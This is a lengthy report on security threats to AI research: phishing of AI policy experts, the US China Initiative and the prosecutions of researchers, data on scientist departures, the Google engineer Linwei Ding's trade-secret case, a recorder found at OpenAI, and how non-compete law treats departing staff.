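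The most detailed recent case comes from the security company Proofpoint, which reported in October 2026 on a group it calls TA419. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the group's attempts since at least April 2025 to steal passwords from staff at universities, think tanks, defence contractors and law firms in the United States and Japan. In February 2026 the hackers posed as a senior employee of Anthropic to approach a think-tank analyst. From July they posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office, and later as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker.

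The first email was harmless and might invite the target to join a fictitious "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to help with a Senate report on export controls. Anyone who replied received a link to a fake Microsoft login page, which passed whatever they typed, including the one-time code, to the real Microsoft service. The login succeeded, and the hackers kept the session cookie, a small file that keeps a user signed in. They ticked "Keep me signed in" to make the cookie last longer.

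The emails almost certainly existed. Reuters' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) independently found one recipient, Alex Engler, a former White House official who now heads a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Engler thought the message was slightly off and asked others in the field about it. The link to China is less certain. Proofpoint inferred it from the malware, the internet infrastructure and the choice of targets, and Beijing has long denied carrying out cyberespionage.

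The case is relevant to British universities mainly because the same method would work on them. Neither article names a British target, and the recent campaign involved fewer than 10 people. Proofpoint thought the campaign pointed to an interest in American policymaking "rather than technology theft alone". *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (Axios, 2024) reports an earlier Proofpoint case that is closer to technology theft, in which a Chinese-speaking group sent malicious software to fewer than 10 people connected with one leading American AI organisation.

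Visa vetting and deal screening do not protect against this sort of attack. Proofpoint recommends passkeys, which replace the password with a cryptographic key that works only on the genuine website, so a fake page has no login details to pass on. Universities could introduce passkeys without becoming less open, which makes them easier to justify than most of the 13 recommendations.

### Academic freedom and "smart openness"

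Academics have resisted research security. A guest commentary from RUSI, a defence think tank in London, reports that some still joke that they would be happy if the North Koreans stole their research. Their more serious objection is that almost any technology can have a military use, so if possible misuse were enough to justify a restriction, officials could restrict nearly everything. Academics would then lose the freedom to choose their partners and publish their findings. Vetting by nationality also burdens people who have done nothing wrong, and in the United States some academics were prosecuted.

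The RUSI commentary concedes that the point about military uses may be correct, but objects that people use it to shut down discussion of proportionate controls. Under the proposed compromise, sometimes called "smart openness", researchers publish and collaborate by default and restrict only the parts of a project that carry a particular risk. In the detector project, the universities could publish the method but keep the companies' emails on a British server. They could also wait until publication to share the code.

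This is a sensible way to run that project, but only if someone can identify the risky parts. The professor may know too little about the partner, and the university's security office may know too little about AI. The RUSI commentary warns that growing security bureaucracies could turn a difficult judgement into box-ticking. Smart openness therefore needs the information Hughes and colleagues wanted from the government. Without it, cautious universities will restrict too much and careless ones too little.

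### Since the study

Britain opened its Foreign Influence Registration Scheme in July 2025. The scheme rests on the National Security Act 2023, so it was not a response to the study. The government's *Sector specific guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* explains how it applies to research projects and funding. Under the stricter tier, people must register activities they carry out in Britain at the direction of certain foreign powers. Registration makes that direction visible but does not stop the activity. The tier initially covered Russia and Iran but not China, so it would not have applied to the detector project.

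In August 2025 the Turing Institute agreed to a government demand to do more work on defence and national security, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). Employees had alleged that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, threatened to withdraw its funding if it refused. With more defence work, the institute will probably hold more research that foreign states want, and will have to apply its own advice to researchers who are used to publishing.

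## The China Initiative and the screening of researchers

US Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage, and the programme ran until February 2022. The Justice Department tried to deal with the risk through criminal prosecution after research had started, whereas British officials try to vet foreign researchers beforehand.

A Department of Justice fact sheet lists ten goals for the China Initiative. One was to find important trade secret cases and give investigators the means to pursue them. Another was to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", the department's term for researchers in laboratories, universities and defence companies whom China co-opts into passing on technology.

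The second of these goals extended the programme to professors, but prosecutors could seldom charge them with theft, because most university research is meant for publication and is not a trade secret. Prosecutors could more easily show that a researcher had left a Chinese job or grant off a form. They were particularly interested in the Thousand Talents Plan, through which the Chinese government paid scientists working abroad to take full-time or part-time posts in China.

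The Justice Department never published a full list of its cases, so Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao compiled one for MIT Technology Review in December 2021. They found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Only 19 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law on trade secret theft, while 23 concerned "research integrity", which mostly meant undisclosed foreign ties. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. The share was low partly because some cases were still open and many of the accused hackers were in China, out of reach of American courts.

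Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. That alone doesn't prove bias, since a programme about China will find more suspects with links to China. *US unfairly targeting Chinese over industrial spying, says report* (Guo, 2021) describes stronger evidence of bias from a study by the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans. It found that prosecutors brought Economic Espionage Act charges against people of Chinese heritage disproportionately often, but won convictions in a significantly smaller share of those cases than in others. More spying by China could explain the higher rate of charges but not the lower conviction rate, which suggests that prosecutors brought weaker cases against people of Chinese heritage.

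### Three professors

Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, also had a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology. An FBI agent began investigating him on suspicion of economic espionage and asked him in April 2018 whether he belonged to the Thousand Talents Plan. Hu said no, and the agent believed him but kept investigating. In February 2020 prosecutors charged Hu with fraud and false statements rather than espionage. They alleged that he had hidden his Beijing post to get grants from NASA, which by law cannot fund joint work with China.

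The judge acquitted Hu in September 2021 (*United States of America v. Anming Hu*, US District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, 2021). Hu had repeatedly answered "no" when his university's forms asked about outside employment, and the judge was willing to assume that he had meant to deceive. But fraud requires an intent to harm the victim, and NASA had received the research it paid for. Prosecutors also could not show that Hu knew the law covered him. His university had told staff that it understood the law not to apply to faculty. The Beijing contract paid about $4,700 a month for at least two months a year, or roughly $9,400 for two months, and the university's policy gave payments above $10,000 as its example of an interest to disclose.

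Agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021 over alleged omissions in a grant application. His laboratory closed and his research group broke up. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, before trial. According to the *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2022), they had obtained new information about whether the omissions were "material", meaning capable of influencing the funder's decision, and concluded that they could no longer prove their case.

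In December 2021, a jury convicted Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department and is not of Chinese descent, on six counts. The IRS's *Former Harvard University professor sentenced for lying about his affiliation* (2023) describes his three-year Thousand Talents contract with a university in Wuhan, which entitled him to up to $50,000 a month, $150,000 in living expenses and about $1.5 million for joint research. He lied about the programme to Defense Department investigators, caused Harvard to mislead the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and hid the income from the tax authorities. His sentence was the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of home confinement and a $50,000 fine.

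None of the charges against Lieber was about stealing research. In April 2025 he moved to Shenzhen, where he now runs a state institute for connecting brains to computers, with its own chip-making equipment and a primate laboratory (McGreevy, 2026, *Harvard scientist convicted of lying about China ties rebuilds brain-tech lab*). Supporters of tougher measures see the move as proof that China's recruitment works. It also shows that a conviction for lying does little to protect know-how, because Lieber took his skills with him.

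Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general for national security, ended the initiative on 23 February 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022), he maintained that real security concerns had motivated the cases, but said that grouping them under one country's name had contributed to a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. In academic cases, his division would now weigh the evidence of intent, whether the omission was material and how closely the case was connected to national or economic security. If prosecutors had applied that test from the beginning, they probably would not have charged Hu.

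The Justice Department kept its power to prosecute theft after the China Initiative ended, and it later brought its best-known AI case, against the Google engineer Linwei Ding.

### Did the initiative drive scientists away?

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2023, is the most cited evidence. It includes a survey and a count of departures.

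The survey covered 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Of the people avoiding grants, 84% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, which is similar to what had happened to Hu. Still, 89% of all respondents wanted to contribute to American scientific leadership.

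The percentages are probably too high. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which formed in response to Chen's arrest, distributed the survey through its members and Chinese-American professional associations, so worried people had more reason to answer. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and add that respondents knew what the survey was for. Two other surveys gave similar results, though they may share the same bias. Asked why they felt unsafe, 67% of respondents cited government investigations, but almost as many (65%) cited anti-Asian hate and violence.

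To count departures, the researchers used a database of scientific papers. They looked for people with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later published only from Chinese ones. The counts for four of the years, with totals added, are:

| Field | 2012 | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science | 85 | 110 | 196 | 298 |
| Mathematics and physical science | 193 | 279 | 416 | 639 |
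| Life science | 192 | 294 | 393 | 478 |
| Social sciences and others | 20 | 32 | 57 | 75 |
| Total | 490 | 715 | 1,062 | 1,490 |

The total grew by 46% in the three years to 2015, by 49% in the three years to 2018 and by 40% in the three years to 2021. More people left each year, but the growth rate did not rise after the initiative began. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarising the published version, puts the increase in departures after 2018 at 75%. That figure covers moves to every country, and two-thirds of the scientists went to China. It also needs to be compared with the growth before 2018.

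The departure dates are also imprecise, because the study dates a move by the first paper a scientist publishes after their last American one. Many of the "2019" departures must therefore reflect decisions made before the initiative began in November 2018. The pandemic affected the figures for the next two years, and China was offering returning scientists more money, laboratories and prestige every year. The data are consistent with the initiative pushing some scientists out, but they cannot show how many would have left anyway.

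Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, had a better way of separating cause from trend, although they studied a different crackdown. In August 2018 the NIH, which funds medical research, asked universities to look for undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021 its investigations had involved at least 214 scientists, and 90% of the cases concerned China. The study compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. Anything that affected both groups equally drops out of the comparison:

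effect = (change for the China group) − (change for the other group)

Citations fell for both groups, because recent papers have had less time to collect them. Log citations fell by 0.96 for the China group and 0.87 for the others, so the China group lost about 9% more. After adjusting for earlier productivity, Asian heritage and other differences, Jia and colleagues put the extra loss at 10.5%. The number of papers in medical journals fell by only about 2%.

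The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, and was widest in fields that relied most on NIH money and Chinese partners. That makes it fairly likely that the investigations, or the political tension around them, caused the decline. It is less clear that the research got worse, because Chinese scientists cite Chinese papers heavily, and Americans who stop writing with Chinese colleagues may simply lose Chinese readers. The study also found evidence, which it called only suggestive, that the China group was more likely to leave the United States after 2018.

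Neither study isolates AI. One combines computer science with all of engineering, and the other leaves it out.

### Why AI depends on these researchers

If Chinese researchers left America, AI would suffer more than most fields, because so many of the best AI researchers there come from China. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top-tier researchers working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Where someone earned a first degree is only a rough guide to where they were born, and the figures are now four years old.

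In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions. Those years include most of the China Initiative, so there was no mass departure at the top of the field. Individual losses still matter. Song-Chun Zhu, who ran an AI centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China and became dean of an AI institute at Peking University. Xie and colleagues recount that a widely shared Chinese article thanked Donald Trump for sending such people home, but nobody has shown that Zhu left because of the initiative.

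Retention figures also leave out students who never came to the United States. In 2020 Chinese students earned 17% of American doctorates in science and engineering, and about 87% of such graduates have tended to stay. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Times Higher Education (*Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*) that a shrinking supply of doctoral students may ultimately do more harm than the departures. She also worried that those who leave take tacit knowledge with them, such as a sense of which research questions are worth asking. If they do, the policy would be transferring know-how to China, which it was meant to prevent.

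China also needs American training less than it did. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, often only a year. Stricter screening in the United States could have affected only that quarter, though a head count does not show whether they contributed more than their share.

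### Screening since the initiative

The government has since relied more on disclosure rules than on prosecutions. President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) in January 2021, and the Biden administration implemented it. It requires researchers who apply for federal funding to list all their posts and sources of support, including foreign ones, on standard forms. Officials check for conflicts of interest and may refuse the grant or ask for changes. Researchers who lie can lose access to all federal funding. Universities that receive large amounts of federal research money must also run security programmes that include training and checks on foreign travel.

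These rules are an improvement on the ones Hu faced. A professor like him would now have to name the Beijing post directly to the funder, which could decide whether to support him before spending anything. The government's guidance also lets researchers correct earlier omissions, and Olsen promised that voluntary corrections would count against prosecution. But losing a job can be as serious as a fine. *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (Donovan, 2026) reports that 119 scientists lost their jobs as a result of the NIH investigations, almost half of those investigated. *Pandora's Box* quotes the agency's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledging in 2024 that government action had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

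In 2023 the Defense Department went further and began rating the foreign ties of researchers on the projects it funds. In January 2026, under the name War Department, it issued a memorandum on the security of fundamental research, after the House select committee had criticized joint work with Chinese military institutions. Because the 1985 directive still protects the results of such research from restriction, the department has concentrated on who takes part in it.

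Visa policy has been less consistent. Since 2020 a presidential proclamation has barred graduate students and researchers with ties to China's military research system. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields, but three months later Trump said he would welcome 600,000 of them. That September he also imposed a $100,000 fee, unrelated to espionage risk, on many new applications for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign specialists.

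Some members of Congress want to return to prosecution. The House voted in September 2024 to recreate the China Initiative under a different name, but the bill never became law. A later proposal, the SAFE Research Act, would withhold federal science funding from researchers who work with institutions linked to foreign adversaries. Donovan objects that Chinese scientists could then force Americans out of a large international project by joining it. That is a serious problem for fusion or astronomy, where a project may need thousands of people, but a smaller one for AI, where most teams can choose their partners.

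### The dispute over whom to watch

Supporters of a tough approach point to the scale of the threat. In *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a report for the technology think tank ITIF, Tromblay (2025) describes Chinese espionage as a coordinated system and considers insiders its most damaging channel. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reports that David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, gave the House select committee a similar account on 25 June 2026. Shedd described a campaign that combines hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and investment.

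Their best argument for screening academics is that an American funder ought to know about the obligations that come with a paid contract in Wuhan, even if no theft is proven. If a researcher hides the contract, the funder cannot judge whether to trust them with an unpublished project. Spies and their employers also try not to leave evidence, so waiting for a proven espionage case may mean acting years too late. This argument is particularly plausible for AI, where a conversation can give away a training method.

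The argument justifies disclosure rules much better than it justifies the China Initiative. As the programme ended, Holden Thorp, who edits the *Science* journals, concluded that investigators had found little if any evidence of trade secrets going prematurely to China (Thorp 2022, *The China Initiative must end*). He was presumably thinking of the academic cases, since Olsen could point to thefts from companies. The government has never shown publicly that the cases against professors prevented real losses.

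AI research in particular also faces pressure for more screening. Nextgov's *China’s AI surge exposes America’s blind spot*, a commentary by Jürgen Wastl of the research-data company Digital Science, points out that China has become America's leading partner in AI research. Wastl wants agencies to map researchers' networks for hidden affiliations, and his company could gain from this. China's position as leading partner could equally show how much American researchers benefit from the collaboration.

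Civil-rights groups accept that Chinese espionage is real but object to treating ancestry or ordinary contact as a warning sign. John Yang, who leads Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked the June hearing for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". The objection is partly about security, because investigators need people in the communities that the Chinese government targets to report approaches from its agents, and Olsen had warned that mistrust alienates those communities.

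Donovan, who once handled research security in the White House science office, thinks the government is focused on the wrong thing, because NSPM-33 protects federal money but not ideas. If an agency rejects an applicant over ties to China, the applicant still has the idea and now has a reason to look for money elsewhere, perhaps in China. His main historical example is Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The United States detained and deported Qian in the 1950s as a suspected communist, and he went on to build China's missile programme. We can't tell from one exceptional engineer how often this happens, but in AI, where a few people direct very expensive projects, even rare cases could do serious harm.

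Donovan would instead sort research by how dangerous the technology is. Agencies would classify the small part that could damage national security and leave the rest open. They can hardly do this now, because the National Science Foundation and the NIH have no officials who can classify new information at the secret or top secret level. He also wants an independent cost-benefit analysis before the government adds more rules. He quotes an estimate that strict access controls could roughly double the cost of a research programme with a budget of $1–3 million a year.

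Classification would be a crude way to protect AI research, since it would exclude most of the foreign students and staff who do the work. Wagner and Simon (2026), in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, propose three categories between full openness and classification. Green fields would be fully open, yellow ones would need registration and safeguards, and red ones would be classified or closed to foreigners. Scientists would help decide which fields belong in each category. But the red category relies largely on existing government lists of critical technologies, one of which includes "artificial intelligence" as a single entry. The scheme would help only if it divided AI more finely, for example by separating the mathematics of learning from the control of weapons.

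Donovan also proposes paying more attention to private firms, which produce most sensitive technology. He would offer government contracts or lighter paperwork to encourage industry groups to secure their own intellectual property. This suits AI better than further checks on professors, because companies hold most AI secrets. But vetting company staff raises the same questions about nationality and evidence, and a company that excluded everyone with ties to China would lose many of its best researchers.

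## Theft by employees: the Google conviction and the OpenAI charge

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019, about nine years after he moved from China to California. Vetting him then would probably have found nothing, because he first spoke to a recruiter in China in 2020 and began copying files in 2022. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing AI trade secrets and of economic espionage for China. The judge has since thrown out the espionage conviction, and Ding is appealing against his conviction for theft.

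### What Ding could reach and what he took

Ding worked on the software that makes thousands of chips in Google's data centres act as one computer for training and running AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job entitled him to see confidential documents on the hardware, the software and the models they supported.

Prosecutors said the former Google engineer copied 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, to a personal Google account, and that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets (Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*). The Wire China reports that 2,425 pages contained alleged secrets. These are presumably the "more than two thousand pages" that the Justice Department mentions in its announcements.

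The secrets fell into seven categories. Three covered Google's own AI chips, called TPUs: their components, the machines built around them and the software that manages them. Two covered the machines and software Google built around GPUs, the AI chips it buys from another company. The last two covered a network card that moves data quickly between machines. None covered trained models or methods for training them.

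The GPU documents were more practical for a start-up than the TPU designs, which would have been of little use without a factory willing to make the chips. In February 2023 Ding and a Chinese business partner were planning to buy large numbers of Nvidia chips and connect them into a supercomputer, although the United States had restricted sales of those chips to China a few months earlier. Prosecutors' expert witnesses testified that the documents would let him skip much of a design process that had taken Google over ten years.

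### How Google found out

Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs. Google's software monitored and logged certain transfers, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

| Date | What Ding did | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Uploaded his first 129 files | Logged the transfers |
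| June 2022 | Received an offer to become technology chief of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up | |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Stayed in China and met investors for Rongshu | |
| By 2 May 2023 | Had uploaded more than 1,000 files | |
| 24 November 2023 | Pitched his own start-up, Zhisuan, to investors in Beijing | |
| 2 December | Uploaded more files while in China | Noticed the upload |
| 8 December | Denied that he planned to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted everything | Closed the case |
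| 14 December | Booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January | |
| 26 December | Resigned, giving 5 January as his last day | |
| 29 December | | Learned of the Beijing pitch, cut off his access and found the earlier uploads |

Google's logs recorded the theft for a year and a half before anyone searched them properly. On 8 December, an investigator called Ding, who was in China, with concerns about 66 recent files, some of which suggested that he might be planning to recruit colleagues. The investigator accepted his explanation. Google did not look further back until three weeks later, when it received a tip about the Beijing pitch.

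Google also had an alarm for employees whose badge and network connection appeared to be in different places. Ding had asked a former intern to scan his badge in California while he was in China. This could have set off the alarm, but the indictment does not mention that it did. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

### His Chinese companies

Rongshu offered Ding 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800 at the time), plus a bonus and shares. He left Rongshu in April 2023, after several investors had turned it down, and founded Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about his involvement with either company.

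That autumn Zhisuan joined a training programme run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm, which took a 7% stake. Prosecutors alleged that Ding deceived MiraclePlus as well. He named a Google vice-president he had never met as a reference and, they said, set up a false email account to answer in the man's name. According to a slide at the Beijing pitch, fewer than ten people in the world could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips, and Ding was one of them.

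Ding also approached state-linked organisations. Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, offered to invest 10 million yuan if MiraclePlus's founder took part, according to a message Ding sent the founder. Ding met officials of a government technology zone in Chongqing and applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach an international level of computing power. This all happened in the last months of 2023, and half of the case was later decided on that timing.

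### What prosecutors must prove

Prosecutors charged Ding with two offences under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Both require a trade secret, so prosecutors must show that the owner took reasonable measures to protect the information. The offences differ mainly in the intent each requires.

| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | The thief intends an economic benefit for anyone other than the owner | The thief intends or knows that a foreign government, instrumentality or agent will benefit |
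| Harm to the owner | The thief must intend or know that the owner will suffer | Not required |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |

A foreign instrumentality is an entity that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates, as Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* explains. This can include a state-owned company but not an ordinary start-up in Beijing.

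Ding tried to have the espionage charges dismissed before the trial, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the Act requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure (Courthouse News). The law therefore covers a thief who acts alone and hands nothing over, but prosecutors must still prove what that person intended.

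### Reasonable measures in a firm that shares widely

Google guarded its buildings, logged file transfers and required two-factor authentication. Every employee signed a confidentiality agreement. Prosecutors alleged that Google had also limited the documents in question to staff whose work related to them.

Ding's lawyers described Google as a much more open company. They said that more than 160,000 people could open many of the 105 documents, some of which had no confidentiality notice, and that Google had already published some of the information in patents (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)). Grant Fondo, one of the lawyers, said of Google's confidentiality labels, "No one seemed to know what the system was."

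The legal test is awkward for such a company because its engineers benefit from wide access to documents. An engineer who wants to know why a large training job has slowed down may need documents from several other teams, and can't predict which ones. Restricting access slows this work, but leaving the documents open lets a thief's lawyer argue that the company never treated them as secret. Contracts and logs avoid most of the delay, but they deter or record theft rather than block it.

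On 29 January 2026, after deliberating for about three hours, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven for each offence. It evidently found that Google had done enough to protect at least some documents in every category. The verdict is encouraging for companies with open internal libraries, but it doesn't bind other courts, and few companies keep records as thorough as Google's.

Ding's other defence was that he had taken notes to remember his work. Fondo told the jury that Ding had not used the documents, passed them on or offered them for sale. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the documents or opened them after uploading them, but they showed that a MiraclePlus executive had watched a video in which, they alleged, Ding described Google's technology as his own product. They also argued that he had uploaded more documents when investors asked for more technical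 detail.

### Why the espionage verdict fell

The charges covered files that Ding had uploaded by April 2023, while the evidence of his interest in the Chinese state dated from September to December. Chhabria told prosecutors that he could not infer from this later conduct what Ding had intended when he uploaded the files (Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*). The prosecutors replied that Ding could have planned all of it as early as May 2022.

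Prosecutors also pointed out that he had downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was already courting state bodies. Chhabria doubted that moving already stolen files was a second theft, and added that prosecutors had not presented it to the jury as one. Fondo said they could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences" at the trial.

On 29 June Chhabria refused to overturn the theft convictions, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He found no sign that Ding had meant to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, and concluded that by late 2023 Ding had at most developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted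 of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

The indictment also accused Ding of possessing stolen secrets. He still had them that autumn, but the charges covered only conduct up to April. Prosecutors might have had a stronger case if they had charged the later months, though they would still have had to show that selling services to state bodies counted as using the stolen secrets to benefit those bodies.

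On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year in prison minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000.

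Ding's sentence was shorter than the 18 months that Anthony Levandowski received in 2020 for stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving car programme (U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*). Levandowski's case involved no foreign state, and President Trump pardoned him a few months later. Walter Liew, an engineer who sold DuPont's method for making a white pigment to Chinese state-owned companies, received 15 years in 2014. He had signed contracts with them worth about $28 million, and prosecutors lacked that kind of evidence against Ding. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its case against the companies a week into their trial, without giving a reason.

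Ding's case raised the same suspicions of bias as the China Initiative. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country (Law360's *USA v. Ding*). Ding later argued that prosecutors had removed potential jurors of Chinese descent because of their race. Chhabria rejected the argument in June 2026, finding that the prosecutors had given credible reasons unrelated to race.

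In October 2026 the State Department also sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, along with MiraclePlus and three related entities, under a 2023 law on trade-secret theft, as China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports. The sanctions prohibit Americans from investing in them or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds. Officials can impose them without proving a case to a jury. The sanctions may deter other investors from backing a founder with stolen files, but here they also punished a firm that prosecutors thought Ding had deceived.

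### The recorder at OpenAI

Searching file transfers would not catch someone who records a conversation. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive meeting room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the FBI's complaint, which contains only allegations. According to the complaint, the room had no camera when the device was installed, but nearby cameras recorded Alfozan close to the room about six times in September. He had no permission to enter it. A camera that OpenAI added later filmed him checking behind the television. The FBI also alleges that he repeatedly used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms and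 calendars, and that he left a bag containing his wallet and a second recorder in another room.

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with one count of intercepting oral communications, and he has pleaded not guilty. They have not accused him of acting for a foreign state. This charge is easier to prove than theft of trade secrets because prosecutors don't need to show that anyone discussed a secret or that OpenAI had protected it.

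IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) describes later court filings by both sides. Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer and are still investigating what he meant to do with them. His lawyer says prosecutors acknowledged that they had no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of unregistered work for Saudi Arabia. A court released him on a $1 million bond in late November, but prosecutors have asked it to revoke his release.

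OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Recordings could still be valuable, because people in an executive meeting may discuss which projects work and which the company has abandoned. Ordinary precautions, such as cameras and regular searches of meeting rooms, would help prevent such recording with little disruption to the company's research.

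### Approaches from outside

Foreign intelligence services can also try to recruit or deceive employees who have no plan to steal anything. In December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that spies were approaching staff at leading AI companies more often and more aggressively. The report, as summarised by IANS, drew on court records and more than 20 interviews. It named China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and rival companies as threats.

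One engineer in Google's AI division described meeting a woman at a New York gym who said she came from a small town near where he grew up. She later suggested lunch near his hotel. He became suspicious and reported her. Google's security team told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the newspaper, but that doesn't establish who she worked for.

A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected "honey traps", in which a spy uses romance or sex to gain access, had nearly doubled in a year, though employees may just be reporting more of them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's figures are firmer. It identified about 2,900 attempts by foreign entities to obtain sensitive information or technology in fiscal 2025, up from more than 2,700 in its previous report. But those figures cover defence contractors and universities with security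 clearances, so they provide little evidence about AI companies.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google advised their staff on such approaches this year. The advice included avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars. Some companies discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad. Telling employees how to report a strange encounter seems sensible, and it worked for the engineer in New York. Avoiding strangers is harder for researchers, who go to conferences largely to meet them. Excluding single men from conferences abroad would penalise them for their private lives, and married men can be targets too.

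### Leaving for a rival

Most people who take know-how to a competitor do so lawfully. California, where many of the leading AI companies are based, has since 1872 voided nearly all non-compete clauses, which are contract terms that stop people from working for a rival after they leave. An engineer there can resign from one laboratory and start at another right away, as long as they don't take the first laboratory's files.

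The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology cluster around Boston, where employers could enforce such clauses. Employees who moved between Californian firms took their ideas with them, so a company lost some of its knowledge but gained other firms' knowledge by hiring. AI companies still work like this. Noam Shazeer returned to Google and later moved to OpenAI, and in 2025 Meta recruited much of its new "superintelligence" laboratory from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

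Britain allows reasonable non-compete clauses. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to stop some departing London staff from joining rivals for up to a year, while still paying them. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated for 2012 to 2023, it falls by almost two-thirds in a year. Much of what a researcher knew on leaving would then be out of date. But the researcher loses a year of work in a fast-moving field, which is a good reason to choose an employer in California.

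Companies can sue departing employees over confidential information they take. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. The company alleged that he had copied confidential files to a personal device, and a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

A month later xAI sued OpenAI itself, accusing it of hiring xAI's employees to obtain xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file a new version. xAI had described what its former employees did, but had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI encouraged them to take secrets or used what they took, and hiring several people from the same rival is not enough to support the claim.

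### Where skill ends and a trade secret begins

In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked Ding to tell his engineers about Google's internal library, and asked whether it was confidential. Ding, who still worked for Google, replied that the documents were, but "knowledge is not" once someone has left the job. He was only partly right. Employees may use the general skill and experience they have gained, but the Economic Espionage Act protects secret information however it is stored, which can include a person's memory.

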